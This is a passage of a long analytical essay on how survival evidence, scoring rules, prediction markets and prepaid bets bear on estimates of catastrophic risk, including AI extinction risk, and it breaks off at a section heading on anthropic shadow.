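Physicists have tried to make up for the shortage of years by treating natural events as trials. In 1999 and 2000, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert every atomic nucleus it met until it had consumed the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions on the Moon, which has survived for 4.5 billion years. From the Moon's survival, Busza and colleagues calculated upper limits on the chance of disaster during the collider's planned ten years. In their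 revised paper, these ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of supernovae to get a main limit of 2 in 100 million.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how both groups had presented their results. Dar and colleagues had written that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but their calculation showed only that an early disaster was unlikely. If each of the 50 million ten-year runs in that period had a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of disasters would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

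Kent also stresses the difference between a bound and an estimate. The Moon's survival is compatible with a risk of zero, which current physics predicts, and with any risk up to the limit. So someone who relies on the limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were that high. With six billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of Busza's limits corresponds to 60,000. Kent doubted that the collider would have been allowed to run if it had been certain to kill 120 people. After his criticisms, Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the limits and said that the theoretical arguments against strangelets were convincing on their own.

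Even the limits assume that cosmic-ray impacts on the Moon are comparable to collisions in an accelerator. A fragment produced when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would be moving very fast, while one from a head-on collision in an accelerator might be nearly at rest and so more likely to react with the matter around it. The Moon's survival rules out only frequent production of strangelets that could survive the impact and consume the Moon. Applying this result to the collider requires assumptions about how strangelets form, move and break up, and neither group quantified its confidence in those assumptions.

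The same applies to AI. Four years in which weak systems do no great harm may not be evidence about the risk from stronger ones. Excluding annual risks above 53% also does not show whether the real figure is 40% or zero.

Treating a bound as an estimate can also make a danger look too small. A genetic screening test had given about 13,000 correct negatives when it gave its first positive, for the newborn daughter of James Smith, who co-wrote the contrast-agent study. The rule of three gave an upper limit for the test's false-positive rate, and using that limit as the rate put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%. An upper limit is not cautious here, because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result less alarming. Winkler and colleagues instead used their average estimate of the rate and put her chance at 5.3%, almost three times as high.

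### Why survival barely supports very low estimates

Suppose one forecaster gave a 0.01% risk of catastrophe by 2030 and another gave 1%. If 2030 arrives safely, the likelihood ratio is 1.01 in favour of the lower figure, which would raise an observer's confidence in that figure from 50% to 50.2%. The same evidence would do even less to distinguish an estimate of one in a million from one of one in a thousand. People who give very low estimates will nearly always see the date pass safely, even if their estimates were a hundred times too low.

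The support for a tiny probability therefore has to come from argument, and arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

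Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The chance of a flawed argument followed by disaster is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the disaster happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

A one in a thousand chance of error is probably generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error should be higher, although physics may do better than medicine. Dar and colleagues' strangelet argument took around 30 steps. A one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance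 that the argument fails, far above the risk it was meant to bound.

After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety case. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, though it depended on a model of how planets form and could itself be mistaken.

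Ord and colleagues don't think the uncertainty is hopeless, because if one argument for safety fails, an independent one may still hold. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and their effects would then be visible elsewhere in nature. Even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed old stars. The black holes would be dangerous only if all of these arguments failed. Ord and colleagues still wanted more work on how likely the arguments were to fail together.

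This reasoning affects estimates as low as the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030. If there were a 1% chance that their view of AI was badly wrong, and a 0.1% chance of extinction by 2030 in that case, that possibility alone would contribute 0.001%, ten times their estimate. They can answer that their estimate was an overall degree of belief, not the output of a model, so it already allowed for being wrong. If so, they must have thought 0.001% was far too large an allowance. Ord and colleagues point out that the same correction lowers extremely high estimates. A forecaster whose argument implies a 99.9% chance of catastrophe should give a lower figure, because the argument may be mistaken.

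### Whether quiet years can tell theories apart

A 2026 forum essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, makes a much stronger claim about how weak this evidence is. Its author calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would settle on nearly the same value given the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact qualifies because astronomers can track the asteroid and narrow down its path with each new observation. The author argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe does not qualify, because theories that predict doom and theories that predict safety fit everything seen so far equally well. The author uses the term "evidential screening" for this situation, in which the likelihood ratio between the theories stays close to 1 and people keep whatever probabilities they began with.

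The formal version measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. Screening holds if no catastrophe-free record could separate the leading theories by more than some small number of bits. This describes the tournament's figures well. Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would provide about 0.005 bits of evidence against the experts' figures, and reaching 2100 would provide about 0.15 bits. An observer who starts 90% confident in the experts' figures would still be 89% confident in 2100, and one who starts at 10% would be at 9%.

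But this result depends on those particular forecasts. A theory that gave a 90% chance of catastrophe by 2030 would lose 3.3 bits if nothing happened, which would cut its odds to a tenth of what they were. The ratio stays near 1 only when both theories put little risk inside the period, or nearly the same amount. The essay assumes this and shows what would follow, but the assumption fails for any theory that gives a high risk by a near date.

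The claim that survival is only weak evidence against doom becomes less plausible as the period of survival gets longer. The author writes that even a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out people's starting beliefs. But if the experts' 12% by 2100 came from a constant hazard rate, the chance of a thousand years without a catastrophe would be about one in five. An observer who started at even odds between that rate and no risk at all would then give the experts' rate a probability of about one in six. For a thousand years of survival to leave those odds nearly unchanged, a theory of doom would have to place almost none of its risk in that time, and few people who fear AI think the danger is that distant.

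Screening does protect claims about what would happen if someone built a particular machine, such as the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As long as nobody builds the machine, survival doesn't test such a claim, however long it lasts.

Partial identification, an idea from econometrics associated with Charles Manski, applies when the data and defensible assumptions narrow an unknown quantity only to a range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the recommended response, which is to accept weaker conclusions instead of adding doubtful assumptions to get stronger ones. This approach suits survival evidence well. Four quiet years cut the range of annual risks from 0–100% to 0–53%, at the 95% level, and further quiet years would slowly lower the upper end. They would never raise the lower end, so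 survival alone cannot show that the risk is above zero.

The author argues that the rest of the record, beyond the absence of a catastrophe, doesn't help either. Suppose a company's new model discovers many unknown security flaws. People who expect AI to escape control may think capabilities are advancing faster than safety and raise their risk estimates, while people who expect institutions to adapt may see a useful warning and lower theirs. More evidence of this sort could move the two groups' estimates further apart.

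It could, but an outsider comparing the groups would ask how strongly each had expected the discovery. If the worried group had given it an 80% chance and the other group 40%, the discovery doubles the odds in favour of the worried group's theory, even if the other group now feels safer. So the gap between the two groups' estimates can widen while the evidence favours one of them.

In the discussion under *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a reader raised a similar objection. Aliens on a planet that no meteor had struck could still use physics to work out what a Moon-sized one would do to them. In the same way, the reader argued, people can learn a great deal about AI risk from what they know about algorithms, economics and geopolitics. The author replied that the aliens would agree about the mechanism, but that people disagree about the mechanism in the case of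 AI. Two theories could explain everything observed in the same way and differ only in a part that deals with catastrophe.

Such pairs of theories are possible. It is less clear whether the real disputes are like that, because people who expect different outcomes from AI usually also disagree about how AI systems learn, or about how companies and governments behave, and some of those disagreements have consequences that anyone can check before a catastrophe. The author's remedy relies on this. Rival groups would agree in advance on something observable that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates. The usual criticism of theories of doom is that they make no such early predictions.

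The author also argues that any procedure for scoring "permanent loss of humanity's potential" must misclassify some possible futures, because it has to return a result after a finite stretch of history. This is a sound objection to the idea that a computer could score Ord's definition, but it doesn't apply to the tournament's questions, which a finite record can settle.

### When a probability counts as refuted

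Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a simpler objection to people's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, often called P(doom). It argues that neither a good future nor a catastrophe would show that an estimate of 30% was wrong, because the estimate allows for both. The essay contrasts this with early estimates of the share of people infected with COVID-19 who would die. If an epidemiologist had put that share at 10% instead of 1%, hospital data would soon have exposed the error.

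The complaint is logically correct, and it applies to every probability except 0% and 100%. A run of a thousand heads would be extremely improbable with a fair coin, but it wouldn't contradict the claim that the coin is fair. The essay gives the investor Marc Andreessen's figure as 0%, which one catastrophe would refute.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientific claims must be open to refutation. He saw that the probabilistic hypotheses common in physics were a problem for this view, because observations cannot strictly refute them. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he proposed that scientists decide to treat a sufficiently improbable result as though the hypothesis had ruled it out, and give up the hypothesis if they can reproduce the result.

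The 95% convention is a loose version of that rule. Under it, survival to a date would refute a forecaster who had given more than a 95% chance of catastrophe by then. A forecaster who had given 90% would not be refuted. Yet suppose an observer had thought this forecaster and an optimist who gave catastrophe almost no chance were equally likely to be right. After survival, the observer would give the forecaster only a 9% chance of being right. None of the tournament's median forecasts is near 95%, even for 2100. Popper's demand for a reproducible result is even harder to meet, because humanity can reach the end of 2030 only once.

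But a claim that no single outcome can refute may still gain or lose support. Cosmos Institute gives the example of two people whose estimates are 95% and 50%, and holds that no observation could settle which of them is right. If both mean "by the end of 2030", survival to that date is ten times as probable under the lower estimate as under the higher one. Survival would therefore be strong evidence for the lower estimate, though not proof. An observer who began at even odds would now give it a 91% chance of being the right one. If neither person gives a date, there is no set time to compare the estimates, and the objection is a serious one. Many of the best-known figures for P(doom) have no date.

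A forecaster can make a prediction refutable by naming a date and listing the ways humanity might reach it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell did both in his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind". He wrote that "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would have happened before the end of the century: human life would have ended, the population and civilisation would have collapsed, or a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons would rule the world.

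At the end of 2000, there were about six billion people, many separate governments and several nuclear powers. UnHerd (2021) noted that none of Russell's three outcomes had occurred in the two decades since. His prediction failed because people had survived without a world government. Survival alone would not have refuted it, since he had allowed for survival under such a government.

It is hard to see what Russell's phrase about the unforeseeable would cover, though his defenders could point to it. By 2000, decades of armed rivalry had passed without nuclear war, and one side had collapsed. The collapse surprised almost everyone, but Russell's prediction would also have failed if the rivalry had simply continued. If he meant that the three outcomes together had a 90% chance, and a critic had given them 10%, the actual result, in which none of them occurred, was nine times as probable on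 the critic's view.

The claim that these were the only ways the century could go was false. A forecaster who said in 1950 that there was a 30% chance of a nuclear war destroying civilisation by 2000 would have lost much less credibility. Compared with a forecast of no such risk, the likelihood ratio would be 0.7, so an observer who began with equal credence in the two forecasts would lower their credence in the 30% forecast from 50% to 41%. Survival to 2000 did not show how close the world had come to such a war.

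## Scoring and betting when only survivors can be paid

Under the Brier score, forecasters do best by stating their real probability, but only if someone will be around to apply the score whichever way the question comes out. Extinction leaves nobody to do it. Let p be a forecaster's real probability of extinction by some date and r the probability they report. If the score counted in both outcomes, the expected penalty would be:

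p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

This is lowest at r = p. But if everyone is dead, nobody can charge the first term. What remains is:

(1 − p)r²

If only survivors can be scored, a forecaster who believes the risk of catastrophe is p but reports r expects a Brier penalty of (1 − p)r², which is lowest at r = 0 whatever p is. Someone who believes the risk is 30% expects a penalty of 0.063 for reporting 30% and no penalty for reporting zero. Other proper scoring rules have the same problem, because they all give the best scores to survivors who reported 0%.

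People who think the risk is low have little incentive to understate it. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that bad incentives didn't explain the low extinction forecasts in the 2022 tournament. Most of the prize money was for other things, and he doubted that anyone would adjust a number between 0.4% and 3% for such a tiny gain. The formula supports him, since an honest forecast of 3% worsens the expected score by only 0.0009. But at Alexander's own estimate of 33%, honesty worsens it by 0.073, over eighty times as much. A score that only survivors receive would therefore most distort the forecasts of the people who are most worried.

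### Cancelled questions and extinction markets

An organiser can remove the temptation to forecast low by cancelling the question shortly before its deadline, whatever has happened by then. But this also removes the reward for accuracy, so the organiser can only ask people for their honest opinion.

Prediction markets have the same problem. On Manifold, a site where people trade with a play currency called mana, a YES share in a market on human extinction pays out only when its owner is dead. The pseudonymous forum writer scrooge mcduck says in *scrooge mcduck's Shortform* that such markets trade like opinion polls, and a commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls". The owner of a YES share can still profit by selling it at a higher price, but that is a bet on other traders becoming more worried.

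NO shares do pay, but slowly, and scrooge mcduck points out that traders can get better returns elsewhere. If a real-money market on extinction within three years pays no interest, a trader who is certain of survival and could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay at most 86 cents for a NO share that returns a dollar. This trader has no reason to correct a YES price of 13 cents, because the matching NO share would cost 87 cents. The market could therefore show a 13% risk even if every trader in it were certain of survival.

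Prices can also be inconsistent. A commenter on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct* noticed that traders priced extinction from any cause before 2030 below extinction from AI alone, even though the first includes the second. In an ordinary market, someone would buy the cheaper YES shares and sell the more expensive ones until the gap closed. But here the cheaper shares would be worthless if humanity survived, and nobody could cash them if it didn't. Selling the more expensive ones would make sense only for someone willing to wait until 2030 for a small gain.

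Some market creators ask about a catastrophe that people could survive instead of extinction. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* had a price of 5%. One commenter argued that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone, so a YES share pays only if AI kills half a billion people and leaves Manifold running. The same worry applies less strongly to the tournament's 10% threshold.

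A market can also be conditional on survival. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves N/A, which cancels the trades, if humanity is dead. At one point its traders gave 42% to an "AI winter", 30% to benign superintelligence and 15% to an international moratorium. These prices don't show how likely survival is, because a trader who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 99% could agree on all of them. The labels are misleading too. The creator later ruled that survival without serious political limits on AI counts as an AI winter, even if superintelligence is still coming, and that a superintelligence that has killed many people counts as benign if humanity survives.

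Other creators have written markets on people's opinions of the risk instead of on the catastrophe itself. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* is to resolve by a poll in 2100, in which experts say what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI destroying humanity before 2075. Only survivors can vote, and because they will know that the disaster didn't happen, they may judge the risk to have been much lower than it was. Traders should therefore predict the survivors' judgment. Manifold's *The probability of extremely bad outcomes* (2024) can resolve much sooner, because it pays traders for correctly predicting how AI researchers answered a survey. In March 2026 its creator settled on the 2024 edition of the survey. The median in the 2022 edition was 5%.

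### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring deliberately uses other forecasters' opinions as the target. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with good records into separate teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. The organisers can calculate the scores as soon as the forecasts are in, so scoring doesn't depend on anyone surviving to the deadline.

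It isn't obvious why rewarding people for matching answers should lead them to the truth. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects that people who do it will reach the same answer, then Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too.

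That last assumption is the weak one for AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters discussed the question for four months, and their estimates stayed far apart. Karger and colleagues also list ways the method could fail even with careful forecasters. It rewards forecasters who think the others are biased for predicting that biased answer instead of giving their own, and it rewards those who know something the others don't for ignoring it. To address the first problem, they suggest recruiting people with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased, but this is hard when each side thinks the other has misjudged the whole subject. For the second, they suggest large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

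The researchers tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast COVID-19 cases, the weather, oil prices and similar outcomes for the end of the month. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and told them that prizes would depend on their Brier scores, on how closely they matched a panel of superforecasters, or on chance. The first two groups' middle estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. When the researchers also counted the high and low ends of each person's range, the Brier group did somewhat better than the group matched against superforecasters.

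The result is encouraging for questions that resolve within a month, but less so for extinction. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what actually happened, so people who tried to match them were indirectly predicting real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, classes the setup as closer to "proxy scoring" than to reciprocal scoring proper. When both teams are forecasting extinction by 2100, neither is scored against an outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call measures of this kind "silver-standard" and warn that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

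The tournament used the method differently. Only participants' predictions of one another earned a reciprocal score, so nobody had a reason to understate their own forecast. The organisers then looked at whether people who predicted others well had different views about the risk. As the Forecasting Research Institute reported, they gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar and the institute give these medians for AI, where the top fifth are the people with the best reciprocal scores in each group:

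| Event | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.73% | 0.46% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.088% |

The top fifth of the experts, only five people, were closer to the superforecasters than to their own colleagues. If skill at predicting people correlates with skill at predicting events, this is a reason to prefer the lower numbers. Hadshar cites evidence that the two correlate over short periods, but nobody knows whether they do over decades.

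Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts, so they may already know one another's views.

The lower estimates among high scorers within each group need another explanation, and Karger and colleagues' 2025 analysis of the tournament offers a likely one. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. People often assume that others think as they do, and this mistake loses more points at the high end of the scale. Suppose the true median is 3% and the organisers score by squared distance, as the 2021 paper proposed. A guess of 0.1% is off by about 3 percentage points, while a guess of 30% is off by 27 and receives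 a penalty nearly ninety times as large. Worried participants could therefore score poorly because they misjudged the other participants, even if they were right about AI.

### Paying the pessimist first

Most bets pay the winner once the outcome is known. That works for a bet like *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026), which either side could live to collect. In a bet on the end of the world, the person who expects it has to be paid in advance.

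Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. If AI ends the world before 2030, Yudkowsky will have had the money to spend beforehand and will owe nothing. Otherwise, he owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. The terms mention only AI, but Caplan wrote that he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect afterward.

In spring 2024, Vasco Grilo made a larger bet of the same kind with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Colbourn had said that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and would bring about a 90% chance of doom. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. As Grilo (2024) explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must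 pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo wanted the money to go to animal welfare charities.

Colbourn then also took Yudkowsky's side of the original bet. Caplan paid him $250 in 2026, and Colbourn will owe Caplan $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan pointed out that he would now double his money in under four years instead of about thirteen. He added that people who fear AI should think he is more likely to lose than he was in 2017, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected. As of December 2026, none of the three deadlines has arrived.

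### What accepting the bet reveals

Suppose the pessimist gets $1 now and owes $2 in T years if the world is still there. Savings earn a real rate of return r, meaning the return after inflation. Having $2 at the deadline therefore takes 2/(1 + r)ᵀ dollars today. The pessimist expects to pay only with probability 1 − p, so in today's money the expected cost is 2(1 − p)/(1 + r)ᵀ. The bet breaks even when that cost equals the $1 received, which gives:

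p = 1 − (1 + r)ᵀ / 2

The optimist, who could have saved the dollar, has the same break-even point. Someone who thinks the risk is above it gains by taking the pessimist's side, and someone who thinks it is below gains by taking the optimist's. With a real return of 5%, the three bets compare as follows:

| Bet | Years | Annual real return that would double the money | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
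| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.67 | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | Just under 4 | At least 19% | About 40% |

Taken at face value, Yudkowsky's acceptance shows he put the risk before 2030 above 6%, and Colbourn's shows he put it above 40% for the periods of his own bets. The optimists, Caplan and Grilo, revealed much less because they would have gained from the later bets at any risk below about 40%. Their acceptance is consistent with both Grilo's estimate of one in ten million a year and a one in three chance of doom by the deadline.

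The 2017 figure also depends heavily on the return. At 2% a year, the break-even risk is 35%, and at 5.5% it is zero. Caplan called the deal mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought higher rates very unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario.

The break-even point also assumes that both sides are trying to make money. Yudkowsky explained in the comments on Caplan's post that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol and the other on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning. He jokingly decided to use his bad luck and Caplan's good luck to save the world by betting that it would end. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about AI, but acknowledged that people might read something into his having thought of 2030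 as the most he could reasonably ask for.

In the discussion under Grilo's post, Colbourn said he expected his high-risk investments to return more than 200% by the deadline if humanity survived. That would turn €10,000 into more than €30,000, so he could pay Grilo and keep the difference. His break-even risk would be below zero, so he should take the money even if he were certain that everyone would live. One commenter objected that a pessimist who expects such returns is betting on high returns to capital and not really on doom.

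Forecasts near the tournament's medians are too low for this kind of bet to detect. A lender who would otherwise charge a real rate of 5% on a three-year loan should ask for about 5.35% if they think there is a 1% chance that the world will end before repayment. Small doubts about whether the borrower will pay could easily change the rate by more than those 0.35 percentage points.

Organisers could in principle use prepayment to score forecasters too. Suppose they pay a forecaster who reports a probability r of catastrophe r² − ⅔r³ in advance, and collect r² back if the forecaster survives. Ignoring interest, a forecaster who believes the probability is p expects to gain pr² − ⅔r³. This is highest at r = p, so the rule is again proper. But if the unit is a million dollars, someone who honestly reports 3% receives $882, repays $900 if they survive, and has an expected gain of only $9. The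 rule therefore gives people with low estimates almost no reason to think hard.

### Why not take out a loan?

The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on the 2017 bet, asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody will have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. A bank loan of $1 costs (1 + i)ᵀ to repay, where i is the real interest rate. If that is less than the $2 owed on the bet, the loan is better at any value of p, because both provide $1 now and cost nothing after doom, but the loan costs less after survival. A commenter on Grilo's post suggested that Colbourn could borrow 10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about 15,000 four years later.

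People with savings can spend them instead, which is even cheaper. At a 5% return, spending €10,000 of savings in 2024 would leave Colbourn about €12,000 poorer by the deadline if humanity survived, compared with €20,000 for the bet. The bet can be better than doing nothing but worse than either alternative. What acceptance shows about the pessimist's beliefs therefore depends on whether they had those alternatives.

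Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but he worried that the rate might rise above 15%, and he would have to risk the collateral. Even at 15%, a €10,000 debt would grow to less than €17,000 by the deadline, so the interest alone doesn't justify betting instead of borrowing, though the risk to his collateral might.

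His main reason was publicity. He wanted to show that he took the danger seriously, and hoped to get people who dismissed it to put up money too. He had offered to go as high as $250,000, and thought a small stake wouldn't have drawn enough attention because Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky already existed. The long discussion under Grilo's post suggests that he got some of the attention he wanted. But another commenter complained that people who accept bad odds for publicity make all bets less useful as evidence of what anyone believes. Someone who values the publicity more would accept the same bet at a lower estimate of the risk.

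Colbourn also said that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth much more than twice that amount in 2028, because it might help prevent the disaster. This is a good reason to spend early, but a cheaper loan would also have let him do that.

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. His argument holds for someone who expects the catastrophe before the loan is due. But suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% by 2100 and only 10% within the next three years. For each dollar borrowed for three years at a real rate of 10%, they would have a 90% chance of owing $1.33, for an expected repayment of $1.20. Unless they badly want to spend the money now, they have no reason to borrow. We can therefore infer something from their not borrowing about what they expect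 in the next three years, but very little about what they expect for the rest of the century.

### Whether the survivor will pay

An optimist can lose money even if the world survives, because the pessimist may have spent everything or may forget to pay. If d is the chance of default given survival, the optimist's expected repayment falls from 2(1 − p) to 2(1 − p)(1 − d). The break-even figures in the table are therefore upper limits on the combined chance of doom or default. Caplan's 2017 bet loses money on average if that chance is more than about 6%. One commenter thought the most important question was whether both men or their estates would remember to settle the bet after thirteen years.

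Grilo had a larger margin for nonpayment. He calculated that he needed to receive an average of 60% of the promised amount to beat the 5% a year he expected from shares, and he expected to receive about 90%. He also argued that Colbourn's wish to help others made him more likely to pay. Another commenter found it hard to accept such a bet in good faith, because someone who expects the world to end within four years might reasonably spend all the money on preventing it and worry about their reputation only if they survived. Colbourn answered that he valued his reputation more than the money at stake, and that people who take short-term gains at everyone else's expense had caused the danger.

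Collateral would protect the optimist but defeat much of the bet's purpose. If the pessimist must lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, they have less to spend before the catastrophe they expect than if they had refused the bet. Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his money for the long term anyway, because he gave humanity about an even chance of getting past the next five years. He still found no arrangement that worked well. Someone had told him that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable, an escrow account would tie up the funds, and a cryptocurrency contract would need far more collateral than the debt in case prices fell. He found that trust was easier when the payments were made as donations.

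### What a win would show

If Grilo collects in January 2028, an observer should judge Colbourn by the probability he stated, because the bet could have made financial sense for him at any level of risk. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for human extinction was a little after January 2028, so he gave survival to that date slightly more than an even chance. An observer who began evenly split between Colbourn and a rival who saw almost no risk would, after humanity survived, give Colbourn about a one in three chance of being right about those years. Colbourn's 90% figure depends on artificial general intelligence arriving, so it could stay the same if that had not happened by then.

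Further wins would add less evidence than they seem to. Caplan's two bets resolve on the same day and on the same fact, so winning both would count as only one observation, and Grilo's win would already have covered the first two years of the same period. A perfect record in such bets would also be weak evidence of an optimist's good judgement, because only the optimist can ever collect winnings on an end-of-the-world bet. A commenter on the 2017 bet made a similar complaint about easy wins, saying that he could bet ten Austrian-school economists that the dollar wouldn't collapse into hyperinflation before 2030, but that winning all ten bets wouldn't entitle him to boast.

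An older bet is better suited to the long-run question. Another commenter on Caplan's post wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligent AI that was not aligned and the world was not destroyed. Years without such an AI don't count for either side. Yudkowsky has to pay only if the event he warned about happens without the outcome he predicted. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if he thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will build such an AI and people will survive. But $10 is a small enough sum that he may not have thought hard about the odds.

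## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

One objection to treating survival like other evidence is that people who check whether humanity still exists can only find that it does, so the finding may seem to carry no information. Caplan, for example, has bet that AI will not wipe out humanity before 2030, and anyone alive to check on 1 January of that year will find that he has won.

The worry is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. This is separate from the problem that forecasters can't be paid after extinction, which affects their incentives but not what survivors should believe. The bias hardly applies to the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe, since most catastrophes would leave plenty of witnesses.

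### Where the objection comes from

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, asked how often natural events destroy or permanently sterilise planets. They argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that such events are very rare. Even if something sterilised the average cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had been lucky so far.

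They looked instead for evidence that people could have survived to see even if it had pointed to a high risk. The other planets of the solar system have not turned into black holes or lumps of strange matter, and astronomers can see stars that are more than ten billion years old. This kind of evidence doesn't cover vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a more stable state, because the collapse would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming. It would also stop new planets from forming in the space it had crossed, so if it were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95% confidence that the average time between such events is at least 2.5 billion years. A stricter version of this limit led to their figure of less than one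 in a trillion a year for accelerators.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) correctly objected that for most kinds of catastrophe, a planet's chance of lasting a given time doesn't depend on when it formed. But the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay, where the objection fails. Tegmark and Bostrom's limits don't cover dangers that only new technology makes possible, such as engineered microorganisms.

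Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, expressed the worry as a formula. In their model, a supervolcano erupts in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. In their example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Out of 100 planets like this, 50 have no eruption. The other 50 have one, and people survive on five of them. That leaves people on 55 planets, of which only five have an eruption in their past. In general, the probability that survivors have an eruption behind them is:

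PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the probability of an eruption is 1/2 and humanity's chance of surviving one, Q, is 1/10. Among the cases where humanity survives, the probability that an eruption occurred is 1/11, or about 9%, so the true probability is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier and Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe them out.

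Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the set of past events that no one could find in the record. For example, geologists could never find that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth within the last million years, because no geologists would exist if one had. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) points out that such a disaster could still happen tomorrow. Ćirković and colleagues think the bias mainly affects risks that scientists estimate from the Earth's own history, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. It should barely affect the estimated risk of a collision with a black hole, which astronomers can base on observations of the solar system's surroundings.

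### Thomas's reply

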